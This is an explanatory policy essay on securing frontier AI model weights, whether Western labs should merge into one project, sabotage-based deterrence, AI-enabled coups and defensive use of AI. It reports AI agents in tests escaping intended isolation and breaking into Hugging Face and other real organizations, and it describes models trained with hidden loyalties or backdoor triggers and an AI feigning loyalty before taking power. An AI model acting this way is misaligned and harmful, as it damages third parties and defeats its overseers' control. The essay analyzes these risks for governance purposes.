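Britain's AI Security Institute shows that a government can hire good people for less than they could earn elsewhere, evidently because some want to work on AI safety for the public. Its chief scientist, Geoffrey Irving, had worked at OpenAI and Google DeepMind, and its chief technology officer, Jade Leung, came from OpenAI. In 2025 the institute advertised salaries of roughly £65,000 to £145,000 for most technical recruits.

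But the institute examines models that companies have already trained. Testing takes far fewer people and chips than training, and a researcher who would take a pay cut to look for dangers might not take one to help a government win a race. The British example is therefore better evidence that a state can check companies' work than that it could replace them.

Clearance rules would shrink the pool further by keeping out most foreign researchers, unless the government made exceptions. The Manhattan Project made many, relying on recent immigrants such as Enrico Fermi. It also admitted Klaus Fuchs, a German-born British physicist who passed details of the bomb to the Soviet Union. Stricter vetting might have stopped Fuchs, but it might also have kept out some of the people who made the bomb possible.

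Companies face a milder version of this problem. Some experts RAND interviewed for *Securing AI Model Weights* (2024) insisted that a developer can protect its weights only if it cuts the number of people with access to a few dozen at most. Others thought that unnecessary or impractical. RAND suggests that researchers could work through software that lets them use a model but not copy it, which would reduce the conflict between security and productivity without removing it.

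### Why a company may lose its weights

RAND's report sorts protection into five levels according to the attacker each should stop. It is based partly on interviews with 32 experts from government, AI companies and the security industry.

| Security level | Attackers it should usually stop | What it demands |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Amateurs | Standard commercial products and basic staff training |
| 2 | Professionals who make a moderate or untargeted effort | Good practice throughout the organization, with no gaps |
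| 3 | Criminal syndicates and the organization's own staff | Few people with access to the weights, and a second layer of defence in case the first fails |
| 4 | Routine operations by leading state hackers | Protection built into hardware, at a real cost to productivity |
| 5 | Top-priority operations by the most capable states | Near-total isolation, and some equipment that did not exist in 2024 |

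RAND concluded that level 5 was "currently not possible" and would probably require help from national security agencies. Its conclusion is a little narrower than Hastings-Woodhouse's summary, which refers to motivated states and other well-resourced attackers in general. A company with level 4 security might resist many ordinary state operations without the government's help, but probably not a rival power that had made the company's model a top priority.

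States are hard to defend against partly because they prepare for years. They develop hacking tools, recruit informants and reuse both against many targets, so each additional attack takes little extra effort. A company may spend heavily on securing its network and still lose its model weights through a bribed employee or a careless supplier. RAND warns that extra protection against one kind of attack does not make up for weak protection against another.

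Commercial use makes a model harder to secure. A developer that sells access has to keep its model online, and RAND did not think standard products and methods could protect an internet-connected system from a determined and capable state. A government laboratory with no outside customers could isolate its model much more completely. But it would lose much of that advantage if it let thousands of hospitals, banks and utilities use the model for defence, because it would have to connect the model to them.

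The experts disagreed most about the strongest attackers. Some believed level 3 would be enough against any attacker, while others doubted that any system could seriously hinder the most capable states. RAND's levels are a careful average of informed opinion, and nobody has tested them in a controlled experiment.

Weights are also easier to guard because they are stored in a file, which a developer can lock up more easily than what its engineers know. A later RAND report examines the techniques and design knowledge behind AI progress, which are spread across code, documents, conversations and people's memories. Strong protection of the weights would delay a rival even if this knowledge leaked, because the rival would still need chips and time to train its own model.

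### What the state could add

Sella Nevo, who led RAND's study, argues in *A Sprint Toward Security Level 5* that companies will not close the gap by themselves, for two reasons. First, a company bears only a fraction of the harm if someone steals or tampers with its model. For example, if a foreign power hid a flaw in an American model for use in a future war, the company's peacetime profits would not suffer. Second, spending heavily on security would put a company at a disadvantage unless its competitors did the same.

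When he wrote, Google DeepMind's published plan called for only level 2 protection for models that could substantially help someone cause mass casualties. That level would not be expected to stop a criminal syndicate or a dishonest employee. A company may, however, protect its models better than its published plan promises.

Government agencies have intelligence about foreign spies, as well as some tamper-resistant hardware technology that they have been reluctant to share. They can also stage realistic attacks that Nevo thinks commercial testers cannot match. He would have the National Security Agency, the military's Cyber Command and the CIA stage these attacks every quarter and require companies to fix any critical problems quickly.

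He also found that no existing facility could both make full use of a frontier model and defend it against the most capable states. He recommends building small prototypes first, then full-scale secure data centres, which would cost tens of billions of dollars. A $30 billion programme would take about 4 percent of the four companies' planned capital spending for 2026. The companies could afford this but have too little reason to pay for it. The government has more reason, but Congress would have to appropriate 25 times the amount it refused to give the Energy Department's AI and quantum office.

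Under Nevo's plan, the government would own the secure data centres that house the most dangerous models, and private partners would help run them, much as contractors run the national laboratories. The government would not have to own the developer. A few of these data centres could provide much of the protection that Aschenbrenner wants from a merged national project.

An agency that helps a company by staging attacks on its data centre also learns how to get in. A company might reasonably worry about giving that knowledge to the NSA, which may one day want the weights. Congress or a court could limit how the agencies use what they learn, but outsiders would struggle to check whether they complied.

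### Governments leak too

States have a poor record of keeping their own secrets. RAND lists several US intelligence agencies among the organizations that invested heavily in security and still suffered severe breaches. In 2017, WikiLeaks said it had obtained a large collection of the CIA's hacking tools, and the NSA lost some of its own at about the same time. Criminals and foreign states can reuse such tools. The WannaCry attack that year relied on a tool leaked from the NSA, infected 200,000 computers in 150 countries and disrupted many health care organizations.

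This is close to what people fear from a stolen AI model, and it happened to an agency that many proposals would put in charge of protecting such models. The agency had cleared staff, guarded buildings and the power to have leakers prosecuted, but these did not prevent the loss.

However, a list of famous leaks does not show that governments are worse than companies. Intelligence agencies are among the most attractive targets and have probably fought off many unreported attacks. Google and Microsoft have also suffered serious breaches, and RAND counts at least one case, arguably two, in which one of the most capable AI models of its time was permanently leaked. Several national security experts told RAND that the vast majority of the most sophisticated state attacks they knew of had never become public. A comparison based on published incidents could therefore be badly wrong in either direction.

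### The companies' record in 2026

The year's incidents do not reflect well on the companies. Someone reportedly gained unauthorized access to Mythos Preview, Anthropic's restricted model. Unauthorized use is less serious than theft of the weights, but the restrictions failed on a model where they mattered a great deal.

In July, OpenAI agents taking a cybersecurity test broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. METR investigated and found that about 1,200 agents had communicated with one another, although OpenAI had meant to isolate them, and that about 700 joined the attack. Hugging Face disclosed the break-in four days before OpenAI realized that its own agents were probably responsible. At the end of the month, Anthropic disclosed that its models had breached three real organizations during misconfigured tests, the earliest in April, according to Anadolu Agency.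 Agents at Google and Meta also reached outside systems during tests.

These were failures to contain agents, which is a different job from stopping spies, and a company may guard its weights much more carefully than a test environment. But both jobs depend on isolating computers properly and noticing when something unusual crosses the boundary. OpenAI's slow discovery is the most worrying detail, because a careful spy would try to attract much less attention than several hundred agents attacking another company.

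A government laboratory might not have done better. It would have to run similar tests on similar agents, and a misconfigured network would be just as dangerous there. Military and intelligence agencies do have more experience with isolated networks, and a project without commercial rivals might take more time over its tests. But the public learned about these incidents because companies disclosed them. A classified project could have the same accidents and keep them secret, leaving other laboratories to repeat them.

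The incidents weaken the claim that frontier developers already know how to control what they build. They give much less support to the claim that a government would control these systems better, because there is no comparable public record of a government running frontier agents.

### One test for both

An independent audit of a company and a government facility against the same standard would help more than further argument about past leaks. The *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (2026) could serve as the standard. It turns RAND's highest security level into 43 requirements, covering facilities, hardware, staff and other matters that a developer would have to plan years ahead. Its target date is 2028 or 2029. It builds on the National Institute of Standards and Technology's catalogue of security controls, which federal agencies already use, so auditors could apply it to a national laboratory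 as easily as to OpenAI.

The auditors should also commission the same attack exercise at both sites, because an organization can meet every requirement on a checklist and still miss a weakness that a spy would find. One team could spend the same number of months at each site trying to steal a dummy file the size of a frontier model, first from outside and then with an employee's credentials. The auditors would record how far the team got and how long the defenders took to notice.

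The NSA would have a conflict of interest if it attacked both sites, because it would be judging part of its own government. A security firm that sells to AI companies would have the opposite conflict. A mixed team that reported to a body outside both industry and the intelligence agencies would be more credible, though its members would need clearances and some findings would have to stay secret. The team could still publish the level each site reached.

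If the government site were clearly better at preventing theft, the case for moving the most dangerous models into state facilities would be much stronger, whoever trained them afterwards. If a company with state help did equally well, theft would no longer be a good reason to nationalize the company. If both failed, which seems quite likely before 2028, a change of owner would do little to protect the weights.

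## One project or several, and the effects on racing and power

Better security would help whether the West had one frontier project or several, but the number of projects could matter in other ways. Rose Hadshar and Tom Davidson compare the two arrangements in *Should There Be Just One Western AGI Project?* (2024), a rough note from Forethought, which researches the effects of advanced AI. They consider racing between Western developers, racing with China, theft and the concentration of power. Their best guess is that merging the projects would probably do more harm than good, because it would give too few people too much power. They stress that they are very uncertain, and that no one should be confident that merging would be good.

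### Racing between Western developers

A single project would have no domestic rivals, so Hadshar and Davidson think there would be less racing at home, but perhaps not much less. Teams inside the project could still race each other, and regulation could slow companies down if there were several. Competition can also improve safety, because rival companies look for faults in each other's models, publish safety research to appear responsible, and try to build safer products if customers can tell the difference.

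Competitors who agree to slow down together may break competition law, whereas a single project could slow down without asking anyone. Townhall's opinion column *Don't Pace the Frontier. Point It at Cancer* (2026) reports that after OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face, more than 1,300 employees of frontier developers signed an open letter asking the industry to slow down. The column also mentions a request for an exemption from competition law, which it considers unnecessary now that the companies have signed the White House Accord. But the Accord commits them to oversight and doesn't require any particular speed.

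Townhall proposes another way to reduce racing without a merger. Each developer would promise to use at least 75 percent of its computing power to serve customers rather than to improve its own models. By one estimate, developers now use less than 40 percent to serve customers. Evaluators inside the companies could check the figure, but they would need detailed records of how the chips were used, and a company could label internal research as work for customers.

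### How a longer lead could calm a race or speed it up

A country that is far ahead can pause without being overtaken. Hadshar and Davidson think a pause would be most valuable between the arrival of human-level AI and superintelligence, when the danger becomes extreme and safety research is especially useful. Speeding up American development now could therefore reduce racing later. A merged project could pool all the West's computing power and reach human-level AI sooner.

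Suppose the United States, with several developers, would reach human-level AI in 36 months and China in 42. The United States could then pause for up to six months without losing its lead. If a merger cut the American time to 30 months and China did not react, the lead would double to 12 months. But if China merged its laboratories in response and got there in 33 months, the lead would shrink to three months, and both countries would reach the dangerous stage earlier.

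China would see the Americans speeding up straight away, but would have only a promise that they would pause later. That promise might be hard to keep, because a government that had justified the project as a way to beat China would face political pressure to carry on when stopping mattered most. Bureaucracy and the loss of competing ideas could also slow the merged project, and China might blockade Taiwan to cut off the project's supply of chips.

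The paper considers the overall effect unclear, but its best guess is that racing with China would intensify. That guess could be wrong if China lacks the chips to respond. China's leaders might also prefer to keep several competing laboratories, as they do now. In that case, merging the American laboratories would gain more time than it lost.

### Whether a national project would invite sabotage

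*Superintelligence Strategy*, a 2025 paper by Center for AI Safety director Dan Hendrycks, former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang, co-founder of the data company Scale AI, argues that China might attack an American project as well as race it. A state that alone controlled superintelligence could dominate its rivals, perhaps even by making their nuclear weapons useless. If it lost control of the system, everyone would be in danger. Both dangers would give rivals a reason to stop the project before it succeeded. They might begin by secretly sabotaging training runs, then move to open cyberattacks and finally to strikes on data centres.

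The three authors expect states to anticipate this and refrain from seeking a monopoly. They call the resulting balance Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), after the Cold War's mutual assured destruction. Governments have sabotaged dangerous technology before. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025) cites Allied attacks on Nazi Germany's nuclear programme and US and Israeli cyberattacks on Iran's.

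This counts against the kind of national project Aschenbrenner wants, because it would openly aim for a decisive lead. It also counts against a private company on the verge of the same lead, so leaving AI in private hands would not remove the danger. A rival country cares about how far behind it will fall. Several American companies a few months ahead of China would give it less reason to attack than one project about to leave it years behind.

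The main criticism is that sabotage would not deter states as reliably as nuclear weapons do. Wildeford and Delaney compare the two on seven conditions in *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won’t work*.

| What makes nuclear deterrence work | How AI sabotage compares |
|---|---|
| A missile launch is an unmistakable line | AI improves gradually, so no single step clearly justifies an attack |
| Each side can see missiles coming | A state could hide a project, and rivals could misjudge what its models can do |
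| The victim knows who attacked | An AI attack could imitate another country's methods |
| The victim can still strike back | Nobody knows whether its means of retaliation would survive |
| Retaliation almost certainly works | Developers could rebuild data centres or train elsewhere |
| Weapons do not launch themselves | An advanced AI system might escape control |
| Both sides understand the situation | Few governments yet think about AI this way |

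Gibbons argues more broadly, in *The Manhattan Project Mindset* (2026), that nuclear analogies are misdirecting AI policy. Hendrycks and Khoja (2025), in *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option*, agree that the nuclear comparison has limits, but use those limits to defend the theory. They argue that a state would sabotage a project to stop it from succeeding, not to retaliate, so the state would not need weapons that survive a first strike, and the victim would not need to know who was responsible. This answers two or three of the seven points, but a rival would still have to know when to act, and its attack would have to work.

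Hendrycks has suggested that the line should be thousands of AI systems doing AI research without people. David Abecassis, in MIRI's *Refining MAIM*, replies that this may be too late, because such systems might produce superintelligence before a rival noticed and reacted. AI already helps with AI research, and its share of the work could grow gradually without ever clearly crossing the line. States could demand inspections, but to get them they would have to threaten sabotage over activity they could not yet see. AI Frontiers' *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* also focuses on how hard it is to see what a rival is doing.

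Hendrycks and Khoja answer that most forecasts allow months or years between automated research and superintelligence. They add that a vague threshold for retaliation can still deter. American generals have indicated that a destructive enough cyberattack could bring a nuclear response, and no rival has tested where that threshold lies. Governments may not have long to work out even a vague threshold for AI. Wang, who now runs AI at Meta, warned in November 2026 that forthcoming models could automate AI research, according to Common Dreams' *Urgent Calls to Halt AI Race Grow*.

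There is reason to doubt that sabotage would stop a project. Abecassis points out that developers could restart a damaged training run from a saved copy. Stuxnet, the computer worm that wrecked Iranian centrifuges, probably damaged only about 11 percent of those it could have reached. In the war games Abecassis has seen, the United States and China regularly sabotaged each other's AI projects, and both carried on more slowly, though he admits that the sample is small.

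A simple calculation shows why delay might not be enough to deter a state. Let *V* be what the state would gain from a successful project, *K* the additional loss from being attacked rather than stopping voluntarily, and *s* the chance that sabotage succeeds. The state gains on average by continuing when (1 − *s*)*V* is greater than *sK*, or when *s* is less than *V*/(*V* + *K*). If *V* is ten times *K*, sabotage has to succeed more than about 91 percent of the time to deter the project. Iskander Rehman and colleagues at RAND argue that a state which halts its project loses about as much as one whose project is sabotaged. If so, *K* is close to zero, and only near-certain sabotage would deter the state.

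The threat of a wider war would raise *K*. If *K* equalled *V*, sabotage that worked just over half the time would be enough to deter. But this would turn a threat against data centres into a threat against the country. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) warns that deterrence could become dangerously unstable if AI projects became resistant to covert sabotage and cyberattack, leaving only missile strikes. The attacker might be deterred too, since the United States has said it might answer a sufficiently damaging cyberattack with nuclear weapons. *The jackpot jinx or why superintelligence strategy is wrong* objects that the theory has no Nash equilibrium, so whatever the two sides do, at least one could do better by changing its strategy alone.

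The calculation leaves out caution, and Abecassis accepts that leaders who dislike risk might hold back even when the average result favours continuing. Hendrycks and Khoja also argue that sabotage can be useful even if it only slows a determined rival, because it makes the rival spend money on protection and gives other states time to see what the rival intends.

The critics' objections weaken the case for a stable balance more than the warning about a national project. If sabotage delays projects without stopping them, a project that openly seeks dominance could suffer repeated attacks and still end in a confrontation. A data centre that can keep out foreign saboteurs is a good place to store model weights, but Hendrycks and Khoja warn that heavy protection could look like preparation for a bid for dominance. Abecassis would draw the line much earlier, at the production of advanced chips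 or their concentration in data centres. These are easier to watch, but restricting them would also delay useful AI.

### Theft from one project or several

A single project would have fewer systems to protect and more money to spend on each. It would also benefit from government protection, though several companies could get that too. But it would be a more valuable target, so China might attack it harder and sooner, before its defences were ready. A very large project could also have more weak points than several small ones, because each extra building or employee gives a spy another way in.

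Hadshar and Davidson think model weights would be harder to steal from a single project, but that China would also try harder to steal them. They therefore expect merging projects to protect the weights more against weaker thieves, such as criminal groups, than against China.

A merger could also reduce the United States' expected lead by attracting many more spies. Suppose it lengthened the lead from eight months to 12 but raised the chance of theft from 20 to 50 percent. If theft would erase the lead completely, the expected lead would fall slightly, from 6.4 months to six.

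### What concentrates power

A single project would have more resources than any one of several competitors, and no other developer would have both the skill and the incentive to expose its misconduct. People outside it would probably get worse AI, because companies that compete for customers have to offer better models sooner and at lower prices. The project would also be closer to the government, because a president can pay close attention to one project but hardly to five.

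Power might become concentrated even without a single project if one company pulled ahead, and careful design could make a single project less dangerous. For example, the project could let many companies sell its models, or the law could limit its political lobbying. But competing companies share their models because they need the revenue, whereas a single project would share its models only under a policy that its leaders could reverse. Hadshar and Davidson worry most about this, and they have not seen a design that they think would still work once the project became very powerful.

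### How AI could replace a ruler's supporters

Forethought's *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025) explains the worst version of this danger. Military and other elites carried out more than 200 successful coups between 1950 and 2010. Each needed some soldiers to take part and others to stay out of the way. Dictators also need officials to carry out their orders and workers to keep the economy running. All these people can refuse, leak plans or go on strike, but AI systems that could do their jobs might not.

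The report describes three ways this could happen:

- **Open loyalty.** An institution could replace its staff with AI systems that obey its leader above everyone else.
- **Secret loyalty.** A developer could train a model to appear lawful while it served one person. That model could then help build the next generation with the same hidden loyalty, until some version of it ran military equipment.
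- **Exclusive access.** A few people could keep the best systems for hacking, weapons design or political strategy to themselves.

All three depend on AI much more capable than today's. Forethought estimates that if systems matched the human brain's efficiency by 2030, a developer could run one to ten billion copies, which would do the work of five to 50 billion people because they would never rest. Researchers have trained models to hide their aims until they receive a certain signal, but such deception is still basic and easy to discover. The report's coup scenarios are invented, and it gives no probabilities for them.

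**A company's leaders.** A chief executive could replace engineers with obedient AI and have it insert secret loyalties into models that the armed forces later bought. Or the company could build enough factories and robots to quickly make its own weapons. At present, employees might notice and object, and outside auditors, competitors and military buyers could test the models. The government also has an army and the power to break up the company. But employees are a much weaker check once AI does their jobs, and a company far ahead of its competitors might be the only one able to find the loyalties it had hidden, although factories would still be hard to conceal.

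A head of government, such as a president, would not need to hide as much, because he already commands the armed forces and could insist that military AI obey him. He could also use AI to watch opponents, prosecute them selectively and win elections with better strategy than anyone else could buy. Courts, the legislature, voters and officers who refuse illegal orders could obstruct him. Suppliers could too, if their contracts forbid certain uses and the government cannot change the terms alone.

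The June directive weakens this last check by requiring agencies to ensure that no supplier can cut them off. But it also requires them to buy from several suppliers, as Forethought recommends, which would keep one developer's hidden loyalty from affecting every system. That protection would disappear if all the suppliers built on the same model.

If companies and the government ran a single project together, each could watch the other. Bostrom's dual veto would be a check only while they disagreed. The danger is greatest if they cooperate, or if a director trusted by both replaces the researchers with AI that answers only to him. No other project could examine the results, and the armed forces would depend on a single supplier. Forethought would therefore have legislators and courts oversee the project, divide authority among its senior officials, and ideally involve allied governments.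 An international project would include those governments by design, but they would have a real role only if they had their own experts and direct access to the models.

Some protections would work in all three cases. Separate teams could control different stages of training. Developers could also keep a digital fingerprint of the finished weights in several places, so that others could detect changes to the weights. A powerful leader could remove some of these measures, but Forethought thinks many people would seize power only if an easy opportunity arose.

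Giving more people access also has risks. *Mythos and AI-enabled coups*, a forum post, argues that as hacking ability like that of Anthropic's Mythos spreads, a smaller group will be able to disrupt important systems at a critical moment. Forethought would limit the most dangerous capabilities to several trusted bodies, and would give hacking tools first to those who protect critical systems.

A coup could also make it easier for AI to take power for itself. A comment on the LessWrong version of *AI-enabled coups* points out that the plotters would have to trust their AI, because they could not easily use other people to control it. If the AI were only pretending to be loyal, it might soon take power from the new ruler.

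### Sharing one model between several companies

Hadshar and Davidson suggest a compromise in which a central project does only pre-training and safety testing. Pre-training is the first and usually the most expensive stage, when a model learns from a very large amount of data. The project would have to share models nearly as good as its best with several companies, which would adapt them through further training and sell access. The companies would no longer race to complete the largest training run, but they would still compete to serve customers well.

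The companies could still race when adapting the model after pre-training, a stage that can make it considerably more capable. The central project would have the newest model first, so its leaders could still misuse it. A secret loyalty introduced during pre-training might also survive in every company's version, so the plan would work best if outside bodies could inspect the pre-training closely. The companies might also have to adapt the model inside a shared secure facility, because giving each company a copy of the weights would create more places to steal them from.

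The same paper suggests that several projects could continue, but would need a central body's approval before training significantly more capable models. The leading developer could also have to sell cheap access to models close to its best. A stronger rule would make it sell competitors the weights of models trained with a tenth of the effective computing power (computing power adjusted for better algorithms) used for its best models. If effective computing power grew tenfold each year, competitors could stay roughly a year behind. That would limit the leader's power, but each sale would increase the risk of theft.

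### Evidence that should change minds

The case for merging would be stronger if companies failed to keep the Accord's promises and no regulator could make them slow down, or if China turned out to have too few chips to respond. The case for several projects would be stronger if China began merging its own laboratories as soon as an American merger looked likely. Testing company and government sites against the same security standard would also help to decide between one project and several.

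A useful experiment would be to plant secret loyalties in a few models and ask outside auditors to find them. Forethought recommends something similar as part of a wider test of a developer's defences. If auditors could reliably find the loyalties without using better AI than the developer has, a single project would be much less frightening. If they missed most of them, keeping several developers that can check one another would be important.

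Similar exercises could test the theory of mutual sabotage. Intelligence analysts could use the information they would normally have about a foreign data centre to judge whether it was running automated AI research or an ordinary commercial service. Engineers could measure how quickly a developer recovered from a simulated attack. If the analysts usually guessed wrong, or developers recovered within days, governments would have little reason to rely on sabotage.

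Whether one project is better than several also depends on how likely AI is to escape human control. Hadshar and Davidson put the chance of catastrophe from misaligned AI below 10 percent. Suppose it is 8 percent, and merging the projects would halve it but add five percentage points to the risk of a coup. If the two catastrophes are equally bad, merging makes matters slightly worse, because it removes only four points of risk. If the chance is instead 40 percent, merging removes 20 points and is clearly worthwhile. Hadshar and Davidson doubt, however, that merging would reduce the risk of losing control very much.

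## What a defender needs besides the model

A cautious developer that builds a powerful system first still has to decide when to use it. Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of the grant-making organization Open Philanthropy, called this the deployment problem in 2022, and his answer relies heavily on defence. To protect anyone with a capable model, the developer must also be able to reach the systems at risk, change them lawfully, and finish before attackers catch up.

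### The deployment problem

Karnofsky imagines a company that expects to build transformative AI within a year. It has between six months and two years before less cautious developers could do the same. The company could use the system too soon and find that it has dangerous goals nobody intended, or wait so long that someone else releases a dangerous system first. Karnofsky compares this to a race through a minefield where a single mine could kill all the runners.

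Suppose that using a company's system today carries a 10 percent risk of catastrophe, and that six more months of testing would cut this to 4 percent. During those months, a rival has a 5 percent chance of causing a catastrophe that the company's system could have prevented. Waiting then carries a total risk of about 9 percent, so the company should wait. If the rival's chance is 8 percent, the total rises to about 12 percent and the company should act now. In practice nobody knows these numbers, and Karnofsky warns that developers will find it easy to believe their own systems are safer than other people's.

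Once the company is confident in its system, Karnofsky would have the system find and fix security flaws, search the data it can see for signs of dangerous AI, and speed up safety research. Ordinary commercial use would also help a little, because competition from safe systems would make it harder for a rogue one to make money. A separate monitoring body, anything from a charity to a treaty organization, would track other projects and try to stop the dangerous ones. If these defences could not contain dangerous AI, governments might have to clamp down on AI development.

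Redwood Research's *Planning for Extreme AI Risks* gives the same imaginary company four ways to reduce the risk from other developers' AI. The company can limit the spread of dangerous systems, make safety measures cheaper, persuade other developers to use them, or harden the world against any systems that remain dangerous. Hardening the world is defensive deployment, and most of what needs hardening belongs to other people.

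### Pivotal acts

Eliezer Yudkowsky, who co-founded the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, thinks modest uses of AI would not be enough. In *AGI Ruin* (2022), he expects that two years after the leading developer can destroy the world, five others will be able to as well. An agreement among the leaders to hold back would only delay this, because weaker groups would eventually catch up as chips and algorithms improve. Building a weak, safe system does not stop anyone else from building a dangerous one. He concludes that the first developer with an AGI it can control must use it for a "pivotal act", a single very large action that prevents others from building a world-destroying AGI.

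His usual example is burning all GPUs, the chips that train AI models. He says he does not advocate this, and uses it as a slight overestimate of the power that a real pivotal act would need. He argues that no weak system could carry out such an act. If people could solve the problem without superhuman help, they could start today. A system able to do what they cannot would itself be dangerous, and its developers would have to get it right the first time.

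Arbital's *Pivotal act*, an entry in an online reference work on AI alignment, defines a pivotal act as one that makes a large positive difference a billion years later. The definition is narrow to keep researchers from presenting every useful project as a way to save the world. Curing cancer would not qualify, and a world government that closely monitored dangerous technologies is a borderline case. By this standard, repairing every flaw in Firefox would not be pivotal, because anyone would still be free to build the next AI system.

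Andrew Critch, an AI researcher, agrees that AGI could cause human extinction, but in *"Pivotal Act" Intentions* (2022) he objects to developers that plan to shut down all the others by force, for example by hacking them or destroying their chips. He argues that such a developer would need staff who accepted hostility towards the rest of the world. These staff would struggle to work with outsiders and, as the team grew, to trust each other. Competitors would learn of the plan from former employees, fear for their property and even their safety, and race harder. If the team obtained a powerful system, it would feel pressure to use it before anyone could stop it.

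Critch also sees a gap in the argument for pivotal acts, because a company with AGI would not have to use it directly against its competitors. Long before that point, it could show alarming capabilities to influential outsiders, who could help regulate the technology. He thinks humanity should develop ways to destroy computer hardware in an emergency, such as non-nuclear electromagnetic pulses, but that AI developers should not do this themselves.

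One commenter replied that "Humanity should do X" is not a plan, and that people who favour pivotal acts have usually considered persuading institutions but expect it to fail. The disagreement is therefore largely political, about whether institutions can be persuaded. Events in 2026 slightly support Critch's view, since Trump signed his June order on models with unusual hacking ability after Anthropic had shown selected outsiders what Mythos could do. But developers can decline the order's review of new models, so it provides far less control than Yudkowsky thinks necessary.

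Critch's alternative, in *Pivotal outcomes and pivotal processes* (2022), is for many states and companies to each make part of the change. His example is an "AI immune system", a much more secure internet combined with a network of pulse emitters that shut down equipment running rogue AI. Yudkowsky answered in the comments that the plan sounded milder only because it was vague. He asked who would control the emitters, and what would happen to countries that refused to let anyone monitor their computers. Other commenters worried about false alarms and doubted that anyone could build a detector complex enough to recognize rogue AI but too secure for that AI to hack.

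Securing the internet is the part of Critch's example that requires no force. It can begin with today's models, but everyone who owns a vulnerable system has to cooperate.

### The links of a working defence

Suppose a developer wants to use its newest model to protect a hospital's patient records. The model has to be good at finding flaws, and its safeguards must not block the work. The developer needs enough computing power to search the hospital's software thoroughly, on chips that could otherwise serve paying customers. It also needs the source code or at least a test copy of the system, because experimenting on a machine that doctors are using would be reckless.

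The remaining requirements depend less on technology. The hospital or a court has to give legal permission. The hospital's managers must trust that a repair will not break a scanner and that the developer will not keep patients' data. Someone has to confirm that each reported flaw is real, then write, test and install a fix. All this has to happen before attackers have a comparable model.

A defender that lacks access to the code, engineers to fix it or a way to deliver updates may get little benefit from a better model. A small water company with no engineer to read vulnerability reports would only receive more of them. Some organizations, such as browser makers, have all three, including an update system that users have already agreed to. That makes browsers much easier to defend than hospitals, which run equipment from dozens of suppliers, some of them out of business.

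### The timing condition

For one flaw, a defence works in time if:

**time to find + time to fix + time to install < head start**

Suppose the head start is 180 days. The defenders of a browser take 20 days to find a flaw, 14 to fix it and 7 to get the new version to almost all users. They finish in 41 days, with more than four months to spare. Finding a flaw in hospital infusion pumps also takes 20 days, but the manufacturer needs 90 days to write and test a fix, and hospitals need 200 to install it on every pump. The total is 310 days, so attackers have 130 days in which some pumps are still vulnerable. A model that found the flaw instantly would shorten that period by only 20 days, and one that helped to test the fix might shorten it more.

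Defenders may have somewhat more time than the condition suggests, because attackers who obtain a comparable model must still find the flaw and build a working attack. But defenders may also have much less time. Once a software maker publishes a fix, attackers can compare the old and new versions, work out what changed and attack anyone who has not updated. They may not need a frontier model for this. If an owner installs updates slowly, the head start can effectively end on the day the fix comes out.

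The condition treats each flaw separately, but the same engineers have to fix many flaws. If a model finds 1,000 serious flaws a month and the engineers can fix 200, a six-month head start ends with 4,800 of the 6,000 flaws unfixed, and more computing power would only add to that backlog.

The value of fixing only some of a system's flaws depends on how many an attacker needs. Suppose a system has 100 flaws, any one of which would let an attacker in, and the attacker has an independent 2 percent chance of finding each. The chance of a break-in is about 87 percent. Fixing half the flaws lowers it only to 64 percent, while fixing 90 of them lowers it to 18 percent. If defenders had ten such systems and time for 500 fixes, they would prevent about two break-ins by fixing half the flaws in each system, and about four by fixing every flaw in five systems. But some attacks, including many on modern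 phones, need several flaws in a row. One fix can then block the whole attack, so partial repair helps much more.

Defenders can also choose what to fix first. The browser team in the example could start as late as day 139 and still finish within the head start, so engineers who could work on either might begin with slower systems that can only just make the deadline. Where no fix can arrive in time, the owner can disconnect the device, watch it more closely or block suspicious traffic. Keeping the flaw secret also helps, but only until attackers have a model that can find it.

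These calculations also help explain the dispute over pivotal acts. Cutting the chance of a break-in from 87 to 18 percent is an excellent result for a bank that can restore its records after an attack. But Yudkowsky has in mind a danger where one successful attack could kill everyone, and 18 percent would then be intolerable.

### Who holds each link

In the table below, "owner" means whoever is responsible for what needs protection. In biology, the closest equivalents are patients and the hospitals that treat them.

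| Link | Software security | Biological defence | Action against unauthorized AI agents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model | Developer | Developer; government holds some secret data on pathogens | Developer |
| Computing power | Developer and cloud companies | Developer, cloud companies and government laboratories | Developer and cloud companies |
| Access | Owner; the software's maker has the code | Hospitals and public health agencies, which have samples and case reports | Owner of the machine the agent runs on, often a cloud company |
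| Legal authority | Owner, by consent; government, with a warrant | Government, which authorizes medicines; patients, who consent to treatment | Developer over its own accounts; owner over its own machines; government, with a warrant |
| Trust | Owner | Patients and doctors | Owner, and customers who share its machines |
| People to act | Software makers write fixes; owner installs them | Drug manufacturers and health workers | Security staff of the owner or the developer; police |
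| Head start | Developer can restrict its model, but rivals' progress decides when the head start ends | The same; government can also make dangerous materials harder to buy | The same, unless the agent already has a comparable model |

In all three fields, the developer holds the model and much of the computing power, but little else that a defender needs. The choice between companies and a government project would therefore change the top of the table much more than the rest. A government developer could apply for warrants, but it would still have to persuade a hospital to install its fixes. If it also ran an intelligence agency, it might find this harder than a company would.

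In biological defence, designing a countermeasure can take a small part of the total time. Moderna settled the design of its Covid vaccine in January 2020, two days after Chinese scientists published the virus's genetic sequence. American regulators authorized the vaccine in December, after a trial with about 30,000 volunteers. A model that produced the same design in two minutes would have saved two days out of eleven months. A model could save more time by helping to run the trials or the factories, but regulators would still have to accept the evidence and people would still have to agree to take the vaccine.

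*AI Offense Defense Balance in a Multipolar World* separates measures taken before a hostile system first pursues a goal from those taken afterwards, and the last column of the table covers the later ones. Who can take these later measures against an AI agent depends on where it is running. If the agent uses a developer's model through an ordinary account, the developer can close the account. If it runs a stolen copy of the weights on rented machines, the cloud company can shut them down under its terms of service. If it has broken into somebody's office computer, the owner has to act or let someone else in. The owner may take days to answer an email, and the agent could copy itself elsewhere in minutes.

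An agent on a foreign computer is even harder to stop. One commenter on Critch's immune system proposal asked whether pulse emitters in the United States would fire at equipment in China or Russia. A software shutdown would do less physical damage than a pulse, but the other government could still treat it as an attack.

### Why a company may not repair a stranger's computer

Suppose an AI developer discovers that 5,000 small businesses run an email server with a serious flaw. The developer has a working fix and could install it by entering each server through the flaw. In the United States, the main obstacle is the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act of 1986, which covers practically every computer connected to the internet.

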